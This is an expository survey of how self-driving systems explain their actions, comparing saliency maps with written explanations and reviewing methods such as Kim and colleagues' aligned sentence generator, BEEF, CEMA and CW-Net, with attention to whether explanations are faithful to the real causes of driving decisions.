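One argument for maps is that, although they are harder to read than text, readers can see when a map is unclear, while a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. In *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), adding ordinary attention to the driving network ChauffeurNet produced maps too vague and cluttered to make the network easier to interpret. Anyone looking at the maps could see this, but a language model in the same position would probably still have produced a clear sentence.

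But people can misread a map that seems easy to read. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) describes studies in which people saw sentences with the important words highlighted and reported how they interpreted the highlighting. Their answers varied with word length, position, capitalization and other factors. For images, *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) investigated how a map's characteristics and how software displays it affect people's judgments of whether it captures an object. In the 2018 tests, the maps from scrambled networks looked right even though they were wrong.

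Some errors in sentences, however, are easy to catch. If the display reads "stopping for the red light" and the light is green, a passenger who looks up will know. The argument therefore fails to separate errors about the scene from errors about the cause of the car's behavior. People can often spot an error about the scene in either format by comparing the explanation with the street. They can't spot an error about the cause in either format, because a bright patch on the pedestrian is just as convincing as the word "pedestrian" when the van made the car slow. The argument still supports the narrower claim that people are more likely to notice when a map is uninformative than when a sentence is.

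### What happens when people use them

Direct comparisons of saliency maps and sentences in driving are hard to find, and several studies that seem to offer one compare something else. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) tested "visual" explanations on 340 people, but these were written text, compared with the same text plus a voice. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) put people in real cars with mixed-reality displays that showed what the car had detected, where its attention was, or both, but it had no text condition. Showing what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation, even with no explanation of causes. *What's Happening* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gave passengers a view from above, a map, text and a voice assistant all at once. Average trust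 rose by over 8%, but we can't tell how much of that came from the words.

The closest comparison in driving comes from user tests in Zablocki's slides. The tests measured whether people could discover a flaw in a model that predicted whether a car could turn right. Obstacles on the left side of the road wrongly influenced its predictions. None of the 20 people without explanations noticed the flaw. Another 20 people saw street scenes edited to change the model's answer, and 65% of them found it. Everyone who received written explanations from a system called GIFT found the flaw.

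To produce GIFT's sentences, a language model compared many pairs of original and edited images and proposed general reasons why the model being explained gave its answers. The system then added or removed the objects in question to see whether the answers changed. Traffic in the left lane was among the reasons that passed this test. The result shows that tested sentences can be very useful to an engineer, but not that words work better than saliency maps. The pictures in the comparison were edited scenes, not saliency maps, and the sentences summarized the model's behavior across many such scenes.

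Direct tests of words against saliency maps are available only outside driving. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge whether an AI system was right about a finding on a chest X-ray. Each person saw 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a saliency map, a written explanation, or both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

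| Explanation | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 39.6 |
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Both | 2.05 | 43.1 |

Participants liked text best and maps least. They also thought the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all the systems were equally accurate. Participants' own accuracy across all cases didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with maps and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. People with text alone agreed with the AI more often in general, which sometimes helped. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate than people with maps.

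The results give some support to the idea that people can spot a bad map. Poor maps helped people recognize that the AI was wrong, and the quality of the explanation made less difference with text. But good-looking maps for wrong answers misled people. Combining text and maps worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the AI, which users can't know in advance. In those cases, the combination beat text alone by 7.1 points, maps alone by 4.5 and no explanation by 6.3.

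In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) also found that people overrelied on the AI more often with written explanations than with highlights. They had chosen highlights as the easier format to take in, so which format is easier seems to depend on the task. Neither experiment closely matches a passenger's situation in a car. The clinicians had around 40 seconds to study a still image and make their own decision, while a passenger sees a moving street and usually has no decision to make. Still, both experiments are reasons not to treat people's preference for text as evidence that it helps them judge the system.

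### Tying words to regions

Several groups have tried to link text with pictures, since text is good at giving reasons and pictures are good at showing positions. The review *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, which covers 59 articles, recommends using several channels when each carries different information, and a visual display alone when they don't. A spoken reason combined with a box around the pedestrian would meet the condition for using several channels, but a voice that reads out the text on the screen would not.

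*Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proposes considering what the driver has already seen. Explaining why the car is slowing is redundant and may distract a driver who has noticed the pedestrian, but it could be critical for one who hasn't. In that case, a box around the pedestrian would direct the driver's eyes to the right place faster than a sentence could.

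Chen and colleagues built a model that produces a separate attention map for each word. As it writes "solid line on the left", it compares its current language state with every region of the image and gives the most weight to the regions that match best. The words resolve the ambiguity in their left-turn example, and each map shows where in the image the word came from. They trained and tested the model on 24,921 images with six possible reasons, all about obstacles, missing lanes or solid lines to the left or right. Simple rules then turn the reasons into a driving decision.

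Newer systems produce fuller sentences. *UniDrive* (2026) describes a risky scene and locates the objects involved. In a test with 25 licensed drivers, participants strongly preferred its explanations to those of other models, but the test didn't show how much of this was due to the locations and how much to better text. *Saliency-R1* (2026) builds the link between text and location into training by rewarding a model according to how its saliency maps line up, so the result depends on how faithful the maps are. Kim and colleagues' 2018 system also tied its sentences to the driving network's attention.

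Linking the word "pedestrian" to an image region shows where the word came from, but something else may have caused the braking. Causal filtering could help test this. Before displaying "slowing for the pedestrian", the software could mask the pedestrian, rerun the driving model and check whether the car still planned to slow. If it did, the software would also have to mask any other possible cause, such as a van, first alone and then together with the pedestrian, because either might have been enough to slow the car.

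## Justifying an action afterwards and reporting what caused it

Masking the pedestrian and rerunning the driving model tests an existing explanation. A more ambitious approach is to generate the explanation from the driving model's internal values, so that it reports what caused the action. Kim and colleagues tried this in 2018, and their work brought the distinction between introspective explanations and rationalizations into driving research. A rationalization can take into account what the car did, but not how the network arrived at that action.

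The distinction came from work on classifying photos. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a network that labels a bird a Western Grebe. An introspective explanation would be that a certain filter in the network had a high activation, while a justification would be that the bird has red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues chose to generate justifications because they may be more useful to non-experts. Kim and colleagues wanted a reason in everyday words that also came from inside the network.

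*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) describes the difference as vital for correcting faults, predicting how critical systems will behave, and establishing accountability. In the crosswalk example, an engineer who relies on a rationalization that mentions the pedestrian could spend a week working on pedestrian detection even though the network had reacted to the van.

### A driving network with a sentence generator attached

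The 2018 system has a controller, which drives, and a generator, which writes. The controller works in four steps:

1. An image network turns the latest four camera frames into a grid of 12 by 20 cells, with 64 numbers for each cell.
2. As in Kim and Canny's steering network, the controller gives each cell a weight, and the 240 weights form its attention map.
3. It multiplies each cell's numbers by the cell's weight and adds up the results, which leaves a single list of 64 numbers.
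4. From this list, its memory of earlier moments and measurements such as the car's speed, it computes an acceleration and a change of course.

The generator writes a description and a reason as one sequence, such as "the car slows down" followed by "because it is approaching an intersection and the light is red". For each word, it assigns a weight to each moment of the video. Its input for each moment is the controller's two outputs and a list of image features.

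Kim and colleagues built three versions, which differ in where those image features come from. With strong alignment, the generator receives the list from step 3, so it shares the controller's attention map. With weak alignment, the generator makes its own map, and training penalizes differences between that map and the controller's. In the rationalization version, the generator also makes its own map, but training doesn't penalize these differences.

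Even the rationalization version has some access to the controller's inner workings. It receives the controller's outputs and applies its attention map to features from the same image network. Comparing the three versions therefore tests only whether linking the attention maps helps.

### What the training rewards

The training minimizes a total of three terms:

L = L_c + L_a − Σ log p(word)

L_c covers the driving:

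L_c = Σ [(a − â)² + (c − ĉ)² + λ_c H(α)]

Here a and c are the human driver's acceleration and change of course, and â and ĉ are the controller's. H(α) is the entropy of the attention map, which is low when a few cells hold most of the weight. Raising λ_c makes the map sharper and easier to read, but makes the driving somewhat less accurate. When Kim and colleagues raised it from 0 to 100, the average acceleration error rose from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s², and the course error from 6.06 to 6.17 degrees.

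L_a is the penalty for weak alignment, a measure called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

L_a = λ_a Σ α (log α − log γ)

The sum runs over all cells and moments, α is the controller's weight for a cell, and γ is the generator's. Suppose there are only two cells, and the controller gives the van's cell a weight of 0.8 and the pedestrian's 0.2. If the generator reverses these weights, the sum is 0.83. If it gives the van's cell 0.7 and the pedestrian's 0.3, the sum is 0.03.

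The penalty is asymmetric. If the controller splits its weight evenly between the pedestrian and the van and the generator puts 99% on the pedestrian, the sum is 1.61. If the controller puts 99% on the van and the generator splits its weight evenly, the sum is 0.64. Weak alignment is therefore better at keeping the generator from leaving out what the controller attends to than at keeping it from adding something to which the controller gives almost no weight.

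The last term covers the text. Here p is the probability the generator gave to each word that a human annotator wrote. A probability of 0.5 for "red" gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61.

None of the three terms measures whether the sentence gives the true cause of the controller's output. Suppose the controller slowed the car because of the van, but the annotator wrote that a pedestrian was waiting to cross. A generator that correctly gave "van" a high probability would do worse on the last term than one that gave "pedestrian" a high probability. Alignment would shift the generator's attention toward the van, but "pedestrian" would still be the target word.

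Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and then froze it while they trained the generator, so the sentences couldn't affect the driving. For this reason, Zablocki and colleagues consider the system similar to a post-hoc explainer. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* counts an explanation as a rationalization if it comes from another system or module, which on a strict reading would include all three versions.

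### Reasons from people who weren't driving

The human sentences come from BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), a dataset that Kim and colleagues created for this purpose. It contains 6,984 dashboard-camera videos of about 40 seconds each, more than 77 hours in total, with over 26,000 annotated actions. The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who knew US driving rules. They imagined they were driving instructors and entered what the driver was doing and why in separate boxes. They could rewind the video, so an annotator could watch a car slow down, notice a pedestrian step out afterwards, and go back to fill in the reason.

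These "true" explanations are therefore also rationalizations, but Kim and colleagues argue that they still reflect the typical causes of human driving. For example, a right-turn sign explains a right turn even if nobody knows what the driver was thinking.

Kim and colleagues had two people annotate each of 998 videos to check how well annotators agreed. They compared the sentences using CIDEr, which scores shared phrases and gives unusual ones more weight. When both people had marked roughly the same stretch of video, their reasons scored 97, compared with 28 for reasons picked at random. In 165 clips, the two had also described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored 201. But a reason borrowed from a different video with the same action description still scored 137, which suggests that someone who knows only the action, such as a car slowing down, can often guess the reason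 an annotator wrote.

The guess would often involve a traffic light. Forms of "light" appear 6,116 times in the reasons, while forms of "pedestrian" appear 649 times. At most one reason in forty uses a form of "pedestrian", so the generator had far fewer examples of the crosswalk case to learn from.

*Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the use of outside observers as one of the main limitations of the 2018 work. The *NARRATE* dataset (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by asking the drivers themselves. In the study, 35 experienced drivers and instructors followed a 14.5 km route in Brisbane. They explained 2,050 events, either in the car or in an interview afterwards while watching a replay. The median explanation was 13 words long in the car and 19 in the interview. The interviewers also asked what could have happened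 otherwise and, where relevant, why the driver had not done something, such as change lanes.

These explanations are better evidence of why people drive as they do. But a network that learned from a driver's movements may make them for different reasons, and nobody can ask it what those are. Kim and colleagues concede that it is currently impossible to obtain a real ground truth, or set of correct answers, about the controller's reasons.

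### A difference of five clips

Kim and colleagues used CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr, to compare the generated reasons with the annotators' reasons. The rationalization version scored 61.99, the best strongly aligned version 66.09 and the best weakly aligned version 69.52. A video captioning program that received none of the controller's outputs scored 53.35.

The gap between 61.99 and 69.52 can't be attributed to alignment alone. The best-scoring aligned versions used a controller with sharply focused attention (λ_c = 100), while the rationalization version used one without the focusing term. When λ_c was 0 for all versions, strong alignment scored 62.24 and weak alignment 64.19. Most of the gain appeared only when the controller's attention was more sharply focused.

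Human judges found even smaller differences. Kim and colleagues picked 250 stretches of video at random, had three people rate each reason, and counted a reason as correct if at least two of them accepted it.

| Version | Reasons judged correct | Clips out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 64.0% | 160 |
| Strong alignment | 62.4% | 156 |
| Weak alignment | 66.0% | 165 |

Weak alignment beat rationalization by five clips. Both versions explained the same clips, so the most precise comparison would use how often the judges accepted one version's reason and rejected the other's, which Kim and colleagues don't report. Treating the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of clips gives a margin of error of about eight points in either direction on the difference. In the best case for weak alignment, the judges preferred its reason on five clips and rationalization's on none.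 If the two versions were equally good, a split that one-sided would still happen one time in sixteen, as often as five coin tosses all land the same way up. The ratings are compatible with a modest benefit from weak alignment, no benefit or a small harm.

Strong alignment did slightly worse than rationalization, but the difference was four clips, which is too small to show that either method is better. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller attends to places where something important *could* be, such as a spot where a stop sign might stand, and that this confuses the generator. If they are right, the closer link to the controller made the sentences less convincing.

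The judges could tell whether a reason fit the video but not whether it matched what had caused the controller's action, so their ratings did not measure faithfulness.

### What shared attention shows about causes

Strong alignment guarantees that a cell with almost no weight can contribute almost nothing to the driving or to the sentence. This rules out some false reasons, but the sentence can still be wrong in several ways.

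A cell with a high attention weight may have no effect on the driving, as causal filtering showed in Kim and Canny's network. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that without this filtering, the regions given high weights may not be causes, and they leave it for future work.

The controller and the generator can also use the same features differently, even with the same attention map. Step 3 blends all the cells into 64 numbers. The controller might respond to the numbers that reflect the van's brake lights, while the generator responds to those that reflect the pedestrian.

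Another problem is that the generator receives the controller's outputs. After training on thousands of sentences about red lights, it can predict the annotator's reason for a sharp deceleration fairly well from the action alone.

Finally, the map can't show causes that aren't in the image. The controller also receives the car's recent motion and navigation inputs, so if it slowed partly because the car was already slowing, the map couldn't show that. An earlier design that used a single frame and none of these inputs had an average acceleration error of 6.87 m/s², compared with 2.29 m/s² for the controller. But the controller also used four frames, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the frames and how much from the inputs.

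The best evidence for alignment is an example rather than a score. In one video, the controller's attention map highlighted the vehicle ahead. The aligned versions produced an explanation that matched this, that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalization version, guessing from outside the controller, gave the reason that the car was turning right. A stronger test would collect many such cases, mask the vehicle ahead in each, and check whether both the acceleration and the sentence changed.

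### Learning to drive and explain together

Later systems train the driving and the explaining together. Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues (2020) point out in *Driving Behavior Explanation with Multi-level Fusion* that a trajectory doesn't reveal its cause, because a car can brake in the same way for a red light, a pedestrian or a stop sign. Their explanation module, BEEF, therefore combines the planned trajectory with values from a middle layer of the driving network. The module has no direct access to the camera images, so anything it mentions must have affected values inside the driving network.

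The first test of BEEF used 104 hours of recordings from the San Francisco Bay Area, labeled with six causes of stopping or swerving. On a scale where 100 is perfect, BEEF scored 50.96 overall, compared with 48.39 for a version that used image features without the trajectory. It scored 81.94 for red lights but only 27.19 for crossing pedestrians. It drove as accurately as the same network without an explanation module.

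Training BEEF required correct answers about the network's reasons, and no such answers were available. Ben-Younes and colleagues therefore assumed that a network that learns to imitate a human driver has the same reasons as the driver. The copycat problem shows that this assumption can fail, because a network that mostly continues the car's recent motion can closely match a driver who brakes for a pedestrian, even though the pedestrian isn't the network's reason for braking.

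In their survey, Zablocki and colleagues call this assumption an extrapolation that needs care, since a model may find cues that people don't use. In medicine, for example, models have found visual signs of disease that experts didn't know about. The researchers add that in driving, it seems satisfactory to have models rely on the same cues as people. That may be a good design goal, but training a network to produce human reasons doesn't show that those reasons determine how it drives.

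Ben-Younes and colleagues also adapted BEEF to write sentences and tested it on BDD-X. They included a useful check of how well a program would score if it gave the same reason every time.

| Source of the reason | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|
| "Because the light is red" for every clip | 59.50 |
| Video captioning program | 53.35 |
| Kim and colleagues, rationalization | 61.99 |
| Kim and colleagues, best weak alignment | 69.52 |
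| BEEF's decision features alone | 92.08 |
| BEEF | 97.31 |

The fixed sentence beat the captioning program and came within 2.5 points of the 2018 rationalization version. This may be partly because people explain driving in a few standard ways. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the wording of such explanations, found that they follow a limited set of grammatical patterns.

The score in the table rose most, from about 70 to 92, with a version that used only the last layer of the driving network. Ben-Younes and colleagues classify that version as a rationalization because it works from the decision and not from what led up to it. Adding the earlier layer made the version introspective and raised the score by another five points. But the rationalization had already scored well above the introspective explanations of 2018, so a higher score is a poor sign that a system is more introspective.

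BEEF's sentences can also change when the driving network stays the same. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of words is. In one scene, the most likely sentence gave the stopped car ahead as the reason. Sampling with a little randomness produced "because the light is red" and, in another case, a sentence about traffic stopped at a red light. Ben-Younes and colleagues regard these as consistent, since several reasons can hold at once. But each sentence would give an engineer a different impression of whether the network would have stopped at that light with no car ahead.

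Even with access to a network's internal values, an explanation may not show what caused the action. Zablocki and colleagues point out that a network can encode the pedestrian without its plan depending on that information.

*Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes the stronger claim that joint systems eliminate potential mismatches between the action and the words by producing both in the same forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. This does prevent the words from describing an outdated version of the driving model, but the two outputs can still depend on different things.

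NLE-DM, a network Feng (2025) presents in *A Study on Explainable End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, shows how this can happen. It turns one camera image into a set of features that two separate branches share. One branch chooses among four actions, such as "stop/slow down", and the other among 21 reasons, such as "obstacle: pedestrian". Neither branch receives the other's answer.

Feng varied how much the network's training emphasized reasons and measured the results with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 when none are right. Training on reasons as well as actions raised the average action score from 0.690 to 0.723. But the average score for reasons was lower when the network learned both (0.312) than when it learned reasons alone (0.372). Feng's interpretation is that actions result from their explanations, so better explanations lead to better actions.

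In this design, the stated reasons never reach the action branch, so they can't have caused the action. Learning to predict reasons probably improved the shared features, for example by making pedestrians and traffic lights easier to tell apart. *ADAPT* (2023) reports a benefit in the opposite direction, where learning to predict the car's control signals raised the model's CIDEr score for reasons on BDD-X from 89.7 to 102.6. Both results show that learning either task can help with the other, but not that the explanations report what caused the actions.

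NLE-DM's individual scores show that one branch can choose the right action while the other fails to give the right reason. The network scored 0.760 for choosing to stop or slow down, but 0.440 for giving a pedestrian as the reason and zero for eight of the 21 reasons, including traffic signs and riders. When it correctly stopped for a sign, it must have given another reason or none.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) write their reasons before they produce a trajectory, so the text can influence the driving. But *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found only a weak connection between the text and the driving in four such models.

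### Narrators with no access to the driving network

Other systems don't examine the driving network's internals. *DriveBLIP2* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2025) adapts a general vision-language model to explain driving scenes from video frames. It adds an attention map that marks the objects relevant to driving, which improved the text scores. Unlike the attention map in the 2018 system, this one guides the model that writes the explanation and doesn't show what a driving network attended to.

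*Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (2023) describes a narrator that answers questions about the actions of a software driver trained by trial and error. The paper reports that connecting images and language could "rationalize" the driver's decisions in an intelligible way. "Rationalize" is accurate, because the narrator would give the same answer to the same question about the same images even if someone replaced the driving network with one that ignored pedestrians. It would therefore fail the scrambling test that Adebayo and colleagues designed for saliency maps, however sensible its sentences were.

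The usual ways of judging explanations don't penalize one that justifies an action without reporting what caused it. Zablocki and colleagues warn that human ratings and comparisons with human sentences encourage persuasive explanations, which satisfy people whether or not they are faithful. They also mention confirmation bias. A passenger who has already noticed a pedestrian will take the word "pedestrian" on the display as proof that the car reacted to the pedestrian too.

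A system can claim less by describing the surroundings instead of giving reasons. Feng built a second version of NLE-DM that does this, with labels such as "traffic light allows" and "front area is free of obstruction". Its descriptions scored 0.907 on average, compared with 0.312 for reasons, but it had six labels instead of 21 and used a different set of annotations. A passenger can check such a description by looking out of the window, and it stays true whatever caused the braking. But if "pedestrian at the curb" appears on the display just as the car slows down, most passengers will assume that the pedestrian is the reason.

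## Words produced from a planner whose workings are known

A system can also avoid giving false reasons by first computing what caused the maneuver and then describing it with a program that can mention only what the computation found. The explanation is meant to be faithful because of the system's design, rather than because of training on human explanations. This works only if other software can inspect the planner, rerun it or rebuild part of it.

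### Reading the planner's records

IGP2, a planner that Albrecht and colleagues published in 2021, is suitable because people can understand what its parts mean. It assumes that every nearby vehicle is heading for one of a few goals, such as the next exit, and estimates how likely each goal is from the vehicle's movements so far. Its own car has a short list of possible actions, including continuing, changing lanes, taking an exit and stopping. To choose among them, the planner runs many short simulations. Each one draws a goal and a path for every other vehicle at random, tries a sequence of actions, and scores the result on named quantities such as travel time, collisions and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).

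Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language*, presented XAVI, which turns the records of these simulations into sentences. Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes instead of going straight. XAVI looks up the most likely outcome of going straight and calculates how each score would have differed:

ΔR = E[R | actual plan] − E[R | alternative plan]

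Here E[R | plan] is the average score across the simulations that followed that plan. XAVI also estimates how much each vehicle's path affected the car's choice of actions. A fixed grammar then combines the alternative, its effects and their causes into a sentence.

The researchers ran XAVI ten times in each of two simulated scenes, with random starting positions and speeds, and compared its sentences with explanations from IGP2's developers. In one scene, the car changed lanes to get past a vehicle that had cut in front of it. XAVI's explanation matched the developers' explanation that going straight would probably have taken longer because the other vehicle was about to exit. In runs where the two vehicles started close together, XAVI also found that going straight would probably have caused a collision.

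The other scene shows that a sentence built from the planner's own records can still be false. The car needed to turn right, and XAVI explained that if the car had turned left, it would not have reached its goal "because vehicle 1 likely turns left". But turning left would have missed the goal whatever any other vehicle did. The grammar used "because" to link the missed goal to vehicle 1, which, as Gyevnar and colleagues note, affected the car's motion but wasn't directly responsible for this outcome.

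XAVI's developers also concede that without a formal proof, they can't claim it is totally faithful to IGP2. One known gap is that when IGP2 predicts only one path for a vehicle, XAVI measures that vehicle's influence as zero, however much the vehicle matters. Removing each vehicle in turn and planning again would be more reliable, but it could take a lot of computing.

### Rerunning the scene

XAVI's successor, CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), reruns the scene instead of reading the records of one planning run. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, based it on a theory of how people pick causes. According to this theory, people imagine alternatives that are close to what happened and choose the factors that tend to go along with the outcome. CEMA does something similar with a simulator:

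1. It receives a question in coded form, such as "why", "change lanes left", "future". The researchers wrote these codes by hand because CEMA doesn't interpret ordinary language.
2. It rewinds the scene to a moment before the maneuver.
3. It simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued, using IGP2 to predict the other vehicles and to plan the car's response.
4. For each run, it records whether the car made the maneuver and how the run scored on travel time, comfort and collisions.
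5. To find a purpose, it compares the average scores of runs with and without the maneuver, and ranks the differences by size.
6. To find a mechanism, it describes the vehicles' behavior with yes-or-no factors, such as "decelerates" or "slower than us". It then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that uses these factors to predict whether the car makes the maneuver. The factors with the largest weights are the main causes.
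7. It passes the results to SimpleNLG, a program that builds grammatical sentences by fixed rules.

To find mechanisms, CEMA rewinds further, to the start of the car's previous action, so that earlier events, such as another vehicle cutting in, can also turn out differently. It analyzes the periods before and after the start of the maneuver separately, because a factor that favored the maneuver at one moment and counted against it at another could otherwise appear to have no effect.

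The simulations must also include some unlikely behavior, because CEMA can't measure the effect of a vehicle slowing down if the vehicle slows down in every run. CEMA therefore changes each predicted probability θ to (θ + α) / (1 + dα), where d is the number of possibilities and α is 0.1. If IGP2 gives two paths probabilities of 99% and 1%, the adjusted probabilities are about 91% and 9%.

### A lane change in ten simulated runs

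Suppose the car is going straight in the right-hand lane when a vehicle from the left lane cuts in front of it and slows down to turn right. The car plans to move left, and a passenger asks why. The example below uses invented numbers and ten runs instead of 100.

| | Car changes lanes (6 runs) | Car stays in lane (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead decelerates | 5 runs | 1 run |
| Vehicle behind accelerates | 3 runs | 2 runs |
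| Average travel time | 20 s | 24 s |
| Average jerk | 0.8 m/s³ | 0.5 m/s³ |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |

Changing lanes cuts travel time by 4 seconds, changes jerk by 0.3 and doesn't affect the number of collisions. Saving time therefore ranks as the top purpose. But this ranking depends partly on the units. If time were measured in minutes, the saving would be only 0.07, and jerk would rank first.

To explain the mechanism, CEMA uses logistic regression to weight each factor by how much it changes the odds of a lane change. When the vehicle ahead decelerates, the car changes lanes in five runs and stays in its lane in one, so the odds of a lane change are 5 to 1. When the vehicle ahead doesn't decelerate, the odds are 1 to 3. The first odds are 15 times the second, so a regression with this factor alone would give it a weight of ln 15, or about 2.7. The odds are 3 to 2 whether or not the vehicle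 behind accelerates, so that factor alone would get a weight of zero. CEMA fits all the factors together, so its weights can differ from these.

In the real version of this scene, CEMA answered that changing lanes would "decrease the time to goal". When asked follow-up questions, it gave the reasons that the other vehicle would be slower than the car and would decelerate and turn right. CEMA could also answer a "what if" question, saying that the car would have gone straight if the other vehicle hadn't cut in.

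IGP2 randomly chooses the other vehicles' paths before it plans the car's response, so the runs resemble a randomized experiment, in which a factor that correlates with the maneuver is likely to be one of its causes. The factor "slower than us" is an exception because it compares the other vehicle's speed with the car's after the maneuver has started. If the car moves into an empty lane and speeds up, the other vehicle becomes slower by comparison, so this factor can be partly an effect of the lane change.

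### How well CEMA's explanations did

The causes CEMA identified agreed with the explanations of IGP2's developers in all four test scenes, which included a roundabout and a junction where another driver stopped to let the car in. The main causes stayed the same in an expanded lane-change scene with 20 vehicles and 180 factors, most of them irrelevant. They also changed little with fewer simulations or much less certain predictions of what other drivers would do.

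This is good evidence that CEMA finds causes reliably in a small, simple simulation. But the developers' explanations were their own interpretations of what IGP2 was doing. A more direct test would have been to remove the vehicle that CEMA named and check whether the car still changed lanes.

The researchers also had 200 people rate CEMA's sentences alongside some of the best human explanations from their HEADD dataset. Half the participants saw CEMA's sentences in bold and learned that the car had generated them. The paper reports that CEMA's advantage was significant when its sentences were not highlighted. However, the full statistical results in the longer 2023 version of *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* point the other way. For people who had never used a self-driving car, they imply these average ratings out of 5:

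| | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's highlighted | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| Not highlighted | 3.09 | 3.10 |

Without highlighting, people rated the two kinds of explanation almost identically. That is still a good result for sentences built by fixed rules, and it suggests that an explanation can be just as convincing when the cause is computed first.

### Commentary from decision trees

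CEMA needs a planner that it can rerun. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) tried to do without one by training a simple, readable model to predict what a car would do and then explaining that model's predictions.

They began by recording a driving instructor who thought aloud while driving around London. He usually announced what he saw, including the type of road user, its position and what it was doing, and then his plan. He also made "what if" remarks, for example that he would have got stuck behind another vehicle if he had tried to pass a bus.

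To produce similar commentary, the researchers trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on 2,755 labeled video frames. Its inputs were the most important road user in each of three lanes, the traffic light and the car's next planned action. It predicted whether the car was stopping, moving, or changing lanes to the left or right. The software explained a prediction as follows:

1. It found the trees that made the prediction and chose the one whose conditions recurred most often among them.
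2. It read off the conditions on the path through that tree, such as "traffic light is not green".
3. It kept the conditions that contributed most to the prediction, as measured by SHAP, a method for dividing credit among inputs.
4. It converted those conditions into set English phrases.

One result was "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops". For a "what if" explanation, the software looked for a nearby branch of the tree that led to a different action and reported which condition would have to change.

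Twenty licensed drivers judged the explanations for twelve short clips, three for each action. On average, 14 of the 20 rated the explanation of a stop as correct, compared with only 2.3 for a lane change to the right. Omeiza and colleagues give several reasons for the difference:

- **Few examples.** Lane changes were rarer than stops and straight driving, so the forest had less to learn from.
- **Wrong predictions.** The forest was right about 75% of the time overall and did better on stopping and moving. In one clip it mistook a lane change to the right for driving straight on, and the explanation was that the light was green.
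- **Missing causes.** The inputs left out fixed and roadside objects. In another clip, the car moved left and then had to move right again because its lane ran into roadside buildings. The software's explanation was that the car moved left because it next planned to move right.

The forest's inputs also suit stops better than lane changes. A single frame can show a red light, which is enough to explain a stop, but the reason for a lane change is often what would happen if the car stayed in its lane. CEMA simulates that future, while the forest has only the current frame and the next planned action. The instructor also had preferences, such as a usual lane, that weren't visible on the road.

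Even if the commentary described the forest perfectly, it would explain only the forest, so as an account of the driver's actions it is a rationalization. The same would be true if engineers trained such a forest to predict a self-driving car's actions.

### Putting concepts inside a black-box planner

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, changes the planner itself to make part of it readable. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues introduced the method in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

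The original planner is a neural network that condenses sensor data into an internal summary of the scene. A reward layer uses the summary to score possible trajectories. CW-Net replaces this layer with one that first converts the summary into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner has to use those scores to choose a trajectory, and a display shows the concepts to the person in the car.

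According to *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News), the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labeled scenes and designed it to imitate the original planner's decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of that of leading planners.

In CW-Net, the concept scores shown on the display also determine the planned trajectory. This ties the explanation to the driving more closely than the shared attention in Kim and colleagues' 2018 system, where the driving network and the sentence generator could use the same part of an image for different things.

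The design guarantees that the scores affect the driving, but their names might be wrong. A score called "approaching stopped vehicle" may also respond to other things that often appeared with stopped vehicles in the training data. In the 2024 version, CW-Net's F1 score for recognizing concepts was only 0.31. The display could therefore name a concept that wasn't present in the scene, even though its score had affected the driving.

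Motional tested CW-Net on one of its cars, using an earlier experimental planner with known gaps. In one situation, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason. But the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped, which ruled out the driver's explanation. The driver could now predict that the car would stop at that spot with or without a cone. Tomov interprets this as the planner "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data, but removing the cone didn't prove that.

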